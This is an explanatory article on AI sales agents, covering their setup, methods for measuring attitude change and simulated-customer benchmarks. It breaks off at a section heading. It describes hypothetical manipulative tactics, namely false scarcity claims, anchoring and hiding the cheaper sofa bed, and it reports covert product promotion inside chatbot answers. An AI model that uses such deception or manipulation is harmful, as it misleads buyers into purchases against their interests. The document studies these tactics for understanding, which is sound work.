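# Persuasion by AI sales agents: measuring attitude change and telling persuasion from manipulation

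## What does an AI sales agent do, and what counts as persuasion?

An AI sales agent is a conversational AI system that a seller or sponsor sets up to promote products. It answers questions, recommends products, responds to doubts and often takes the order. Most current agents communicate in writing or by voice and run on large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce fluent replies.

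Persuasion means changing what people think or do by communicating with them, while they remain free to refuse. An agent that gives a customer a delivery date has informed them, but it has persuaded them only if the conversation changes what they think or do. That effect is hard to establish because many people who talk to a shop's agent already meant to buy. Persuasion can help buyers, as when a human salesperson talks them into a smoke alarm they need, or harm them, as when the salesperson talks them into an unnecessary extended warranty.

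### Who sets the goal, who pays, and what the customer sees

The simplest case is a chat agent on a shop's own site. The shop sets the goal and pays for the agent, usually by buying it from a software company. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes Javo, an agent from Tannenbaum's own company that ran on 100 websites from May to September 2026. Every page had a chat button, and product pages also showed a greeting after 25 seconds, at most once per visit. The agent introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant. For furniture and beauty shops the goal was revenue per visitor, for hotels it was bookings minus cancellations, and for repair firms it was enquiries that the firm accepted as serious. On financial advice sites the agent could book a consultation but could not recommend an investment.

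On large marketplaces, brands can also pay for a place in the agent's conversation with a customer. Amazon offers its assistant, Alexa for Shopping, in its app, on its website and on its Echo Show devices, with no paid membership required, and wants shoppers to buy on Amazon. Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) explains that paid product listings can appear inside the chat, and that a sponsored prompt on a product page opens a conversation about the brand. The customer therefore receives help and advertising together. Nearly 20% of shoppers who interact with such a prompt continue talking about that brand.

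In an automated sales call, the seller contacts the customer. Software turns the customer's speech into text, a language model composes a reply and a synthetic voice speaks it (some newer models process audio directly). The company behind the offer pays for the calls and sets their goal, which may be a sale, a renewal or just an appointment with a human employee. The customer has only the audio, with no product page to check claims against and no transcript to reread, and can gain time only by hanging up. In a well-known 2019 field experiment by Xueming Luo and colleagues, a bot telephoned a lender's customers and offered them another loan.

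General chatbots are the least settled case, because people use them for advice on everything, not just to shop at a particular store. The chatbot's provider sets the overall goal, advertisers pay the provider, and the user may pay nothing. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one arrangement, in which adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan see ads based on the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier reactions to ads. Under OpenAI's rules, ads are labelled, appear separately from the answer and don't influence it. The test began in the United States in February 2026, and by August OpenAI had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

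A provider could also put the promotion inside the answer. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, built and tested a system in which the model that answers the shopper's question is also instructed to favour certain products. Users can't scroll past this kind of promotion as they could an ad beside the answer, and they may well take it for neutral advice.

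### How a model becomes a seller

An operator can turn a general-purpose language model into a sales agent with few additions. The first is a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, which the customer normally does not see. In the Javo trial, each site's prompt specified the offers the agent could make, the tone it should take and when it should pass the customer to a person. Salvi and colleagues used instructions alone to make five ordinary commercial models promote sponsored books.

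Operators also connect the model to the shop's catalogue, because its instructions do not supply facts about stock and prices. The agents in Tannenbaum's trial could search the shop's products, check availability, look up the returns policy, fill a basket or start a booking, take contact details and call in a human. The system refreshed its copy of the catalogue, prices and policies every 24 hours. To prevent invented discounts, a filter compared any price or discount in a reply with the shop's data before the customer saw it.

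Some vendors also train the model on sales dialogues. Javo is based on Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, and was trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations, partly to imitate the seller's side and partly to favour replies that had preceded progress towards a sale. This training is optional. The trial's comparison agent was a general model with the same prompt, tools and filter but no sales training.

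The seller's interests can influence the agent at any of these points. A shop that earns more on one product can add a line about it to the prompt, make the catalogue search return it first, or train the agent on conversations in which sellers pushed expensive goods. The customer sees none of these changes, and someone who obtained the prompt would see only the first.

### How many shoppers and sellers use them

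Amazon has published the largest figure for a single assistant. More than 400 million customers used Alexa for Shopping in the twelve months to October 2026, according to company results reported in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* (Constantin, 2026). The number covers anyone who used it in that period, presumably including people who asked only one question.

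The best evidence for general chatbots is web traffic. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) uses the company's own measurements of visits to American retail sites. It reports that visits from links in AI services were up 91% on the year before on Cyber Monday, the day of online discounts after Thanksgiving. Adobe gives growth rates but not the share of all visits, so readers can tell how fast this traffic grew but little about its size. Surveys fill some of the gap, though most come from companies with something to sell. Salesforce, which supplies agent software to retailers, surveyed 501 Australians in 2026, and 20% said AI was now the first place they went when shopping, according to Dynamic Business' *Retailers using AI agents are seeing bigger baskets this Cyber Week*. Buying through an outside agent differs from asking one for ideas, and Amazon's chief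 executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts in October that few customers yet did much shopping through outside agents. Jassy has a commercial reason to think so, as Amazon had blocked Meta's rival agent from its store a month earlier.

Official statistics on sellers are more reliable but less specific. *Companies using AI above all for marketing or sales*, from the Dutch statistics office CBS, reports that 17% of companies with two or more workers used AI in 2025 and that 35% of those, or about 6% of all such companies, used it for marketing or sales. Across the European Union, 20% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, according to Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Just over 34% of the AI-using firms used it for marketing or sales, according to Eurostat data in IO+'s *AI usage soars in European companies*. Use is rising quickly.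 In Germany, the share of firms with ten or more employees using AI for any purpose rose from 26% in 2025 to 37% in 2026, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz*. "Marketing or sales" also includes uses such as a florist having a chatbot draft a newsletter, so the percentages for that category are a rough upper limit on the use of AI sales agents.

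Several of the same sources report that shoppers who use AI are more likely to buy or spend more, but these shoppers chose for themselves whether to use it. Adobe found that visitors from AI services were 72% more likely to buy than other visitors, up from 17% a year earlier. Jassy said that American customers who use Alexa for Shopping spend 50% more per order, and Amazon said earlier that users of its previous assistant, Rufus, were over 60% more likely to buy on that shopping trip. Someone who asks whether a kettle works on an induction hob, for example, is already shopping for a kettle. The assistant may cause some of the difference, but these comparisons can't show how much.

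### A sofa bed for 600 dollars

An invented example helps to distinguish the shopper's interests from the shop's. A shopper has 600 dollars and wants a sofa bed for guests who stay a few nights a year. The shop's site has a plain model for 580 dollars that would do. It also has one for 850 dollars, with a thicker mattress and a storage drawer, and the shop earns more on that one. The shopper opens the chat and types that they need "something for when friends stay over".

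An agent could help this shopper in several ways. It could ask how wide the room is and whether the bed has to go up a narrow staircase, which shoppers tend to forget until delivery day. It could narrow two hundred sofa beds to three, warn that the cheap mattress is thin, and state what a return costs. Salvi and colleagues allow that a dialogue may help people put vague preferences into words, find their way through a large catalogue and think through trade-offs. A good agent might even argue for the 850-dollar model if it learns that one of the guests is a parent with a bad back who stays for a month. It might also advise the shopper to buy nothing if no model fits the room.

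The same agent could also use sales tactics on the shopper. It could show the 850-dollar model first so that the others look flimsy, treat the 600 dollars as an opening bid, or describe the extra 250 dollars as "about 10 dollars a month". It could claim that only two are left when the warehouse is full. It could also never mention the 580-dollar model, even if everything it did say was true.

### Five outcomes that come apart

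If the shopper buys the 850-dollar model, the shop will record a success. Researchers and vendors count various things as success, so it matters which one they mean.

| Outcome | What it means | In the sofa-bed case |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | How favourably the person judges the offer | Rates the 850-dollar model 8 out of 10, up from 5 |
| Buying intent | How likely the person seems to buy, from their own statement or from their words | Writes "I'll probably order it this weekend" |
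| Choice of product | Which product the person picks | Puts the 850-dollar model in the basket and not the 580-dollar one |
| Purchase | Whether the person pays | Completes the order |
| Satisfaction afterwards | Whether the person is content with the product once they have it | Keeps the sofa bed and is glad of it after the first guests |

The shopper's attitude toward a product can improve without any change in their intent to buy it. They may come to admire the 850-dollar model but still have only 600 dollars. Intent can also rise without a change in attitude. If guests are due on Friday, the shopper may order whatever arrives by Thursday and like it no better than before.

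Stated intent is weak evidence of anything further, because people also say things like "I'll probably order it this weekend" to end a conversation politely. An agent's recommendation is even weaker evidence, since shoppers reject about six in ten of the products that AI assistants suggest, according to research that Broderick (2026) reported in *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands*.

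Choice and purchase are easier to confuse, since in a shop they happen within seconds of each other. Salvi and colleagues measured them separately in an experiment with 2,012 regular readers of e-books. Participants picked a book from a real catalogue and could then keep it or take one dollar instead. When a chatbot was instructed to promote certain books, 61.2% of participants picked one of them, compared with 22.4% of those who used an ordinary search page that moved the same kind of books up the results. Yet the share who preferred their book to the dollar was between 30.3% and 38.7% in every group, with no statistically reliable difference. Giving up a dollar for an e-book is a modest substitute for paying, but the same distinction applies to furniture. An agent may move buyers from the 580-dollar model to the 850-dollar one without increasing the number of buyers, or bring in new buyers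 without changing which model anyone picks.

Satisfaction is the outcome that matters most to buyers and that shops observe least well. Tannenbaum's main measure subtracts refunds and cancellations up to 30 days after the trial, which accounts for buyers who act on their regret but misses those who keep a product they dislike. Asking people whether they enjoyed the chat doesn't show whether they are satisfied with the product either. In the book experiment, participants who used a chatbot rated the experience higher than those who used search, but they were no more confident that the book suited them. Satisfaction can also change when the product has not. After the researchers revealed which books the system had promoted, the share of participants keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced active persuasion. It fell by 1.2 points among those who had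 used search, which is within the range of chance.

### Weighing arguments and reading signals

These outcomes diverge partly because of how people process a message. The standard account in psychology is the Elaboration Likelihood Model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in full in 1986. "Elaboration" is their word for thinking about the content of a message. People who are motivated and able to think hard weigh the arguments, so weak arguments do little or backfire. People who are tired, hurried or indifferent rely on surface signals such as a confident tone, a star rating or the number of reasons given. Most real decisions fall between the two.

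In a 1984 experiment, Petty and Cacioppo gave students either three or nine arguments for a new university exam, some strong and some weak. Students who would have to sit the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who would leave before it was introduced responded mainly to the number. An AI sales agent can produce nine reasons to buy the 850-dollar sofa bed in seconds, and a shopper who is considering the purchase carefully will respond to them differently from one who is barely paying attention. Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model also predicts that attitudes formed through careful thought last longer and guide later behaviour better. Two shoppers might both rate the sofa bed 8 out of 10 when the chat ends, but only one of them might still want it a week later.

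## How is a customer's change of attitude measured in a conversation?

Researchers can't observe an attitude directly, so they ask the customer about it or infer it from what the customer writes. They can ask before and after the conversation, or at every turn. To infer it, they now usually give the transcript to a language model. The choice of method can determine whether a conversation counts as a success or a failure.

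### Ratings before and after

In the most common method, customers rate the offer, talk to the agent and then rate the offer again. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of the field, describes studies that measure attitudes with agreement scales or percentages. These studies compare either each person's answers before and after the conversation or the average answers of different groups.

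*User Willingness-aware Sales Talk Dataset* (Hentona, Baba and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to selling. In Japan, 109 people viewed a web page with three fictional pairs of wireless earphones, priced from 11,000 to 33,000 yen, and chatted with what they believed was an automated seller, though five people with sales experience typed the replies. Participants rated how much they wanted to buy the earphones, from 1 to 7, before and after the chat. These ratings measure buying intent rather than attitude, but the procedure is the same for both. The researchers called a conversation successful if the second rating was higher than the first by any amount, and 63 of the 109 conversations (57.8%) were. This rule treats a customer who moves from 2 to 3, and is still unlikely to buy, the same as one who moves from 2 to 7. Few participants were reluctant at the start, as only 26 gave a first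 rating below the midpoint and none chose the lowest.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people answer on a slider from 0 to 100, because a scale with few steps misses small shifts and puts many answers at the ends.

With a scale like this, researchers can report the average shift instead of a count of successes. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people how far they agreed with a British policy proposal, had a human or an AI system argue for it in a text chat, and asked again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Ordinary people acting as persuaders raised agreement by 4.7 points relative to the comparison group, and the AI systems raised it by 8.2 points more than those people did. However, an average doesn't show how the shift was distributed.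 An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move.

People who are asked only afterwards whether a conversation changed their mind tend to express their present opinion, whether or not it is new. Asking what they would have thought without the conversation reduces this problem, but they have to imagine the answer.

### Ratings at every turn

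Two ratings can't show which message made the difference. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, therefore asked participants for a rating from 0 to 100 after every message from the persuader, a GPT-5 model. Most of their conversations had four such messages, on claims such as "Social media are making people stupid". The model argued for the claim if the participant started at 50 or below, and against it otherwise. The researchers then scored the overall change as

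$$(b_{\text{post}} - b_{\text{pre}}) \times s$$

where *b* is the rating after and before the conversation, and *s* is +1 if the persuader argued for the claim and −1 if it argued against. Someone who moves from 30 to 45 after hearing arguments in favour scores 15, and so does someone who moves from 70 to 55 after hearing arguments against.

Moore and colleagues sorted the participants' curves by shape and found two groups. One group of 44 people hardly moved, ending about 4 points closer to the persuader's side. The other 40 people ended about 44 points closer, after a large early shift and a partial drift back. If the sofa-bed shopper behaves like the second group, enthusiasm for the 850-dollar model may peak after the agent's second message and be falling by the time the chat ends. Ratings taken only before and after the chat would miss that peak. However, the groups are small and differ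 mainly in how far people moved, so the finer shape of the curves is uncertain.

Asking people to give a rating on a slider after every message can also distort the ratings. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that people who must repeatedly state a number may start to keep their answers steady. A shop couldn't realistically interrupt its customers this often.

Hentona and colleagues avoided interrupting the chat by having customers rate the seller's messages afterwards. Each customer marked whether each message had a positive, neutral or negative effect on their willingness to go on talking, to give information about themselves, and to accept the seller's goal of a purchase, rating each separately. The seller sent an average of 19.7 messages per chat, so each customer made about 59 judgements on average. Customers already knew how the conversation had ended, which may have influenced their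 ratings.

Customers marked 54.1% of messages as making them more willing to go on talking, but of the kinds of willingness measured, willingness to buy got the fewest positive marks. Willingness to keep talking is therefore poor evidence that a customer will buy. The share of positive marks barely correlated with the rise in buying intent, but customers who gave more negative marks tended to show a smaller rise. Successful conversations had a third to a half as many negative marks as unsuccessful ones. Hentona and colleagues conclude that sellers should above all avoid putting customers off. That may be right, but customers who had already decided against the earphones might have disliked any message about them.

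### Labels from the transcript

Shops have thousands of transcripts but few ratings, so they have good reason to have a language model read the transcripts. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) used a model to label the customer's sentiment in each round of live customer service chats at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. Sentiment differs from attitude towards an offer, since a customer can be cheerful but uninterested.

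The most elaborate scheme for sales is the Chain-of-Attitude, which Li, Liu and colleagues developed at the Chinese search company Baidu (*MADS*, 2025). Their system produces practice conversations between a sales agent and simulated customers, which are language models told to play buyers. Another language model then assigns the customer exactly one of 16 listed attitudes at every turn, and must cite words from the conversation as evidence. The attitudes fall into four groups, modelled on an old advertising scheme in which a buyer moves from attention to interest, then desire, then action.

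| Group | Stage in the advertising scheme | Attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Attention | Refusal, Resistance, Disinterest, Doubt |
| Neutral | Interest | Indifference, Cautious, Hesitant, Weighing Options |
| Positive | Desire | Interested, Attention, Consideration, Seeking Value |
| Acceptance | Action | Active, Cooperative, Satisfied, Acceptance |

A customer's labels in order, for example Doubt, Hesitant, Interested, Hesitant, form the chain. Li and colleagues then pool the chains from many conversations and count how often each attitude follows each other one. If *N*ᵢⱼ is the number of times that attitude *j* came directly after attitude *i*, the estimated probability of that step is

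$$T_{ij} = \frac{N_{ij}}{\sum_k N_{ik}}$$

The denominator is the total number of steps that start from attitude *i*. Suppose the pooled chains contain 200 steps from Doubt, of which 100 lead to Doubt again, 60 to Hesitant and 40 to Interested. The probabilities are then 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Repeating this for all 16 attitudes gives a 16-by-16 table, the transition matrix, in which each row adds up to 1.

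A table of single steps describes whole conversations only under the first-order Markov assumption that the next attitude depends on the current one and on nothing earlier. Under this assumption, a customer who is hesitant after two flat refusals is as likely to become interested as one who is hesitant after a friendly start. Li and colleagues justify the assumption by arguing that the most recent attitude is the best predictor of the next. That is plausible, but Moore and colleagues saw attitudes drift back after large early shifts, which suggests that earlier attitudes also matter.

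Li and colleagues did not use the matrix to measure persuasion. They wanted to know whether their simulated customers varied enough, since language models playing buyers tend to react alike, and for this they computed the entropy of each row:

$$H_i = -\sum_j T_{ij} \ln T_{ij}$$

Entropy measures how unpredictable a customer's next attitude is. It is 0 if an attitude always leads to the same next one, and at most ln 16, about 2.77, if all 16 are equally likely to follow. The row for Doubt in the example above has an entropy of 1.03. The average over all rows was 1.30 for simulated customers described only by basic details such as age and occupation. Adding a star sign to the description raised the average to 1.76, and adding a Myers-Briggs personality type raised it to 1.81.

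A high entropy score does not mean that the agent sells well. Entropy would be 0 if every customer went straight to Acceptance from any starting point, and at its maximum if customers moved at random among enthusiasm, doubt and refusal. Li and colleagues assessed sales success separately, in a loop that rewrites the agent's prompt and in a live deployment.

Researchers could still use the labels to count customers whose attitude improves, provided the labels are accurate. Some labels differ only slightly, such as Disinterest, which is negative, and Indifference, which is neutral. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed list may oversimplify people and that they did not check their automatic scores against human judgement.

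*Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?* (Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska, 2026) checked similar labels by running 552 segments from 15 contact-centre telephone calls through three models, four times each. Only 31 of the 213 measures of callers' states and behaviour were stable enough to meet the paper's criteria. Averages over repeated runs were more stable, so such labels are better suited to studying many conversations afterwards than to helping an agent judge what a customer feels at the moment.

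A model can also give the same label every time and still be wrong. Shen and colleagues gave four models the transcript and the person's first rating, and asked them to predict the second. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.38 to 0.46, where 1 is perfect, and the predictions were off by an average of 14 to 17 points out of 100. GPT-4o predicted too little change, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 predicted too much, so two shops with identical conversations could report different results because they use different models. Results can also depend on how the task is worded. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), models judged whether a message had changed someone's mind, once in the role of that person and once as an observer. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same answer both times in 41% of cases, compared with 90% for GLM-4.7.

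### The attitude-transfer rate

A seller will probably want a single number for attitude change. The attitude-transfer rate is the share of customers who start unfavourable or undecided and end favourable to the offer. It has no agreed standard, and researchers who count something similar use different rules, so a rate means little without its counting rule. Hentona and colleagues counted any rise in attitude. Hackenburg and colleagues counted only people who had opposed the proposal at first, and found that 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports the direction of change in 93 conversations with a persuasive chatbot, of which 37 moved people towards the chatbot's position, 12 moved them away and 44 left them where they were. Some tests of sales agents do not measure attitude.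 *SmartSalesBench* (2026) counts conversations that end in a purchase, and the SalesLLM benchmark, presented in *Sell More, Play Less* (2026), gives no credit for a vague "I'll think about it".

Suppose that 1,000 customers talk to an agent, with these results:

| Attitude at the start | Customers | Favourable at the end | Not favourable at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 600 | 90 | 510 |
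| Neutral | 300 | 75 | 225 |
| Positive | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 245 | 755 |

Of the 900 customers who did not favour the offer at the start, 90 + 75 = 165 came to favour it, a gross transfer rate of 18.3%. A seller who reports only this rate leaves out the 20 customers who favoured the offer at the start but no longer did at the end. With them included, the number of favourable customers rose from 100 to 245, a net gain of 145 in 1,000, or 14.5 percentage points.

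The gross rate also depends on customers' starting attitudes. In the example, 15% of the negative customers and 25% of the neutral ones came round. If the shop had attracted 300 negative and 600 neutral customers instead, the same agent would have had a gross rate of 21.7% without any change in skill. Two agents' rates are comparable only if their customers started with similar attitudes.

### What a control group corrects

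Some of the 165 customers would have changed their minds without the agent. They might have read the reviews, or given a different answer the second time. To find out how many, the shop needs a control group of customers whom it randomly assigns to no agent or a neutral one. If the control group has a gross rate of 12%, the agent's effect is 18.3 − 12 = 6.3 percentage points. That is about 57 of the 900 customers, and the other 108 would probably have changed their minds anyway.

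Much of that 12% could come from regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low or high measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. A customer who has just had a bad delivery may rate a sofa bed 3 out of 10 and, an hour later, give the 6 that better reflects their opinion. The gross rate is especially prone to this error because it starts with customers who gave low ratings and counts only those whose ratings rise. Moore and colleagues' scoring has the same weakness. Their persuader always argued against the participant's initial position, so random movement towards the middle would count as persuasion. To account for this, they had control participants rate one claim while discussing another, such as whether dogs are better than cats.

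Opinions can also change substantially for no obvious reason. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalyses an experiment by Corbett and Tangen in which an AI tried to correct a common misconception. During the follow-up, belief in the misconception fell by 9.8 points among people who had talked to a neutral AI and received no correction.

The control group has to be large as well as random. With 900 customers in each group, the 6.3-point effect has a margin of error of about 3.3 points either way. With 90 in each, the margin would be over 10 points, too wide to tell the effect from zero.

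### Errors that remain

Politeness is a harder problem, because it affects the labels. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activity to estimate, turn by turn, whether a person had been persuaded. In one conversation about giving to charity, the estimate fell sharply when the person refused, as it should, but jumped near the end when the two wished each other a nice day. In Li and colleagues' sample conversation, a simulated customer calls the price of an insurance policy reasonable, says that the family has to discuss it and asks for contact details. The conversation is labelled as an acceptance, although many salespeople would recognise that reply as a polite refusal.

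Customers also sometimes distort their ratings by guessing what the researcher hopes to find and answering accordingly, a problem psychologists call demand characteristics. The effect may be smaller than it sounds. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test by Mummolo and Peterson with over 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not alter the results. But customers who rate an offer straight after a friendly chat with its seller may still be generous for other reasons. Those reasons don't apply to a control group that never met a seller, so a group that talks to a neutral agent is a better comparison.

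Drop-outs can inflate the rate even when every recorded answer is honest. If 200 of the customers who were not won over close the window before the final rating, and the shop leaves them out, the gross rate in the example rises from 165/900 (18.3%) to 165/700 (23.6%), although no more customers like the offer. An agent that annoys sceptics into leaving early would benefit most. Random assignment doesn't solve this if people leave one group more often than the other. In Corbett and Tangen's experiment, 80% of the neutral group answered after two months, compared with 88% of those who had talked to the correcting AI.

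A customer who starts at 10 out of 10 cannot rise, so an agent with many customers who are already enthusiastic will show a small average gain. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started with fairly low agreement and 3.7 among those who started fairly high, and they suspect that the lack of room to rise explains part of the difference. The transfer rate avoids this problem by leaving out customers who are already favourable, but it counts only changes that cross a threshold. If the threshold is 50 out of 100, it counts a move from 49 to 51 but not one from 5 to 45.

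A measure that leaves out favourable customers may also miss the people whom an agent can most easily get to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 participants in which AI systems asked people to sign real petitions. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, but the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment, the effects on attitudes and on signing were almost uncorrelated (0.05). Buying a sofa bed is a bigger commitment than signing a petition, but a shop that picks its agent by transfer rate could well pick the wrong one for sales.

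Changed attitudes also fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation remained after a month. The effect faded faster in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026). A five-minute chat made American Democrats feel 9.75 points warmer towards Republicans than a control chat did, but most of the difference had gone within a week. Both studies concern politics, and opinions about furniture may behave differently. Fading may determine whether a shopper who says "I'll probably order it this weekend" orders at all, while for one who orders during the chat, it matters mainly because they may regret the purchase later.

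Even a lasting, well-measured change may be bad for the buyer. If the sofa-bed shopper rightly doubts that the 850-dollar model is worth the extra money, an agent raises that model's transfer rate by removing the doubt, but not by confirming it and recommending the 580-dollar model.

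## Can simulated customers stand in for real ones?

A developer with ten versions of a sales agent can't easily try them all on real customers. If 3% of a shop's visitors buy, detecting a rise to 3.3% takes about 53,000 visitors per version by the usual statistical standards. Hut and Masoero (2026) point out in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* that such tests also take weeks and engineers' time, and expose customers to versions that may be worse. Simulated customers avoid most of these problems, and no real customer loses money when a simulated one makes a bad purchase. In *SimGym*, Li, Malik and colleagues (2026) sent 600 simulated customers through two versions of an online shop in about five minutes.

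### From customer script to score

In an early example, *Persuasion Games with Large Language Models* (Ramani et al., 2024) used GPT-4 models to play 25 customers of banks, insurers and investment advisers, and surveyed them before and after each sales conversation. In 75 conversations with customers in a neutral mood, the customers' views showed a 71% positive shift, but only 4% of conversations ended in a purchase. In another 300 conversations, each customer had a random emotion, such as anger or loneliness, and the positive shift fell to 56% and the purchase rate to 2%.

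*Sell More, Play Less* introduced a larger and more systematic benchmark, SalesLLM, in April 2026. It has 1,805 scenarios, 1,000 in Chinese and 805 in English, in which an agent sells consumer goods or financial services. Its developers, most of them at the Chinese company Bairong, started with a product and a customer's age, occupation and city, then had a language model add motives and worries. The sofa-bed shopper's script might include the 600-dollar budget, the occasional guests and a fear of thin mattresses. The agent's script contains only product facts and general instructions, so the agent has to find out the rest by asking.

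The customer's script also sets one of five difficulty levels, each with a stated likelihood of buying and a style of behaviour. The scores below, out of 10, are averages over six sales models.

| Level | Stated likelihood of buying | Customer's style | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.80 | Motivated, with a flexible budget | 6.79 |
| Medium | 0.50 | Has concerns that good evidence can resolve | 6.22 |
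| Hard | 0.20 | Sceptical and price-sensitive | 5.45 |
| Very hard | 0.10 | Demands detailed proof and usually postpones | 5.33 |
| Adversarial | 0.05 | Looks for reasons to reject the seller | 4.98 |

The two models talk for up to 20 rounds, and software then scores the transcript:

$$\text{score} = 0.5 \times \text{buying intent} + 0.5 \times \text{selling performance}$$

A classifier rates the customer's buying intent at one of five levels: insulting (2 points), perfunctory (4), no intention (6), potential interest (8) or clear intent to buy (10). A language model scores selling performance from 0 to 10, based on whether the customer expressed willingness to buy, accepted a definite next step, revealed useful information and dropped their objections. The seller's claims add no points unless the customer responds to them.

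A middling score can mean that nobody wanted the product. The agent gets 6 points for intent even when the customer has no intention of buying. If it also gets 4 points for selling performance, its overall score is 5, which is about the average for adversarial customers.

The stated likelihoods are not purchase probabilities either. In about 2,000 conversations, the stated likelihood averaged 0.33 when the customer agreed to a deal and 0.31 when the customer didn't. The developers take this as evidence that the script doesn't fix the outcome in advance. It also suggests that keen simulated customers bought only slightly more often than hostile ones, which is not how real customers behave.

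### Agreement with human raters

The developers trained the intent classifier, a small language model, on 19,178 real marketing conversations in which human experts had labeled the customer's intent. It matched the experts' labels 93.5% of the time on new Chinese conversations, compared with 69.6% for GPT-4o, a much larger general model. Adding ten worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's agreement to 78.4%. The pattern was similar in English. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a newer general model might close the gap.

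Eight people also rated 2,000 of the conversations from 0 to 10. Their ratings correlated with the automatic scores at an average of r = 0.86, and with each other at 0.82. Mixing easy and hard customers can inflate the correlation with the automatic scores, but it was still 0.83 within single difficulty levels. It was lower when the two halves of the automatic score were not weighted equally, averaging 0.73 to 0.80 under three other weightings. The raters were company employees with sales experience, who may share the developers' idea of good selling.

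The developers had human salespeople take the test too, in Chinese, with GPT-4o playing the customer. The salespeople averaged 6.33. Five of the 15 models did better, led by DeepSeek-Chat and GLM-4.6 at 6.74, and the weakest model scored 5.22. The salespeople had at least one year's experience, and the developers describe them as junior to intermediate, not expert. Even that comparison may favour the models, because salespeople learn by persuading people, not GPT-4o. But the models mostly date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

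### Buyers who turn into assistants

Companies train language models to be helpful assistants, and the models tend to revert to that role when playing customers, a problem called role inversion. The simulated customer might start praising the product or ask "How can I help you?" GPT-4o did this in 17.44% of its messages as a customer. Two models built specifically to imitate users did it even more often.

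SalesLLM therefore introduces its own simulated customer, CustomerLM, a small open model trained on more than 8,000 sales conversations involving crowd workers and then on 268 pairs of faulty and corrected replies. Role inversion fell to 8.8% of messages. If the slips occurred independently, about half of conversations with eight customer messages would still contain at least one. CustomerLM's messages were only slightly closer in meaning to those of human customers than GPT-4o's were (0.59 against 0.57 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1).

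CustomerLM resists longer than GPT-4o, and the choice between them changes which sales agents score well. The 15 models' scores with one customer correlated with their scores with the other at r = 0.57 in Chinese and r = 0.24 in English. With 15 models, a correlation of 0.24 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so a developer choosing an agent by its English score might make a quite different choice with the other simulated customer. In Chinese, GLM-4-9B, a small model, came eighth when GPT-4o played the customer and first when CustomerLM did.

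CustomerLM and GPT-4o also react differently to pressure. In one conversation, CustomerLM asked for time to think about buying a fitness tracker, and the sales agent came back with a one-week discount and a warning that stock was limited. CustomerLM told the agent to stop sending messages, and the score fell from 4.74 to 3.80. According to the developers, GPT-4o tolerates such pressure politely, which hides the pressure's negative effect.

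### Twelve reluctant phone buyers

*SmartSalesBench*, which researchers at Samsung's institute in Bangalore released in October 2026, focuses on buyers' resistance. Agents sell Samsung phones to twelve simulated buyers, each with a budget limit, a main fear and a type of argument that starts to win them over. A loyal iPhone user, for example, worries about leaving Apple's other products and softens when the agent shows that specific iPhone features have Samsung equivalents. The software counts a purchase when the buyer writes something like "yes go ahead".

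The researchers ran 13,680 conversations. Agents made a sale in 16.1% of conversations with a limit of five turns, 44.4% with ten and 42.6% with twenty. The agents hardly used the extra turns when the limit rose from ten to twenty, so the lack of improvement doesn't show that persistence is useless. The researchers give conversation lengths under both limits for only one model, which averaged 8.4 turns with a limit of ten and 8.3 with a limit of twenty.

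In another experiment, a store manager took over from the fifth turn if the buyer still showed little interest. The manager relied on authority and urgency and could take up to 5,000 rupees off the price. The sales rate was 0.8 percentage points lower than without the handover, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

All these conversations came from small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Conversion rates ranged from 24.2% with Llama 3.1 8B to 72.6% with Phi-3.5-mini. The researchers regard Phi's buyers as unrealistically easy to persuade but include them in the 44.4% average, which would be 35.0% without Phi. The role-inversion rates are also inconsistent, averaging 0.53% in the main experiment but ranging from 7% to 13% in a separate comparison of the same four models. The comparisons between experiments are more informative than the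 conversion rates themselves, which are weak evidence of how many real people would buy a phone.

### Real customers walk away

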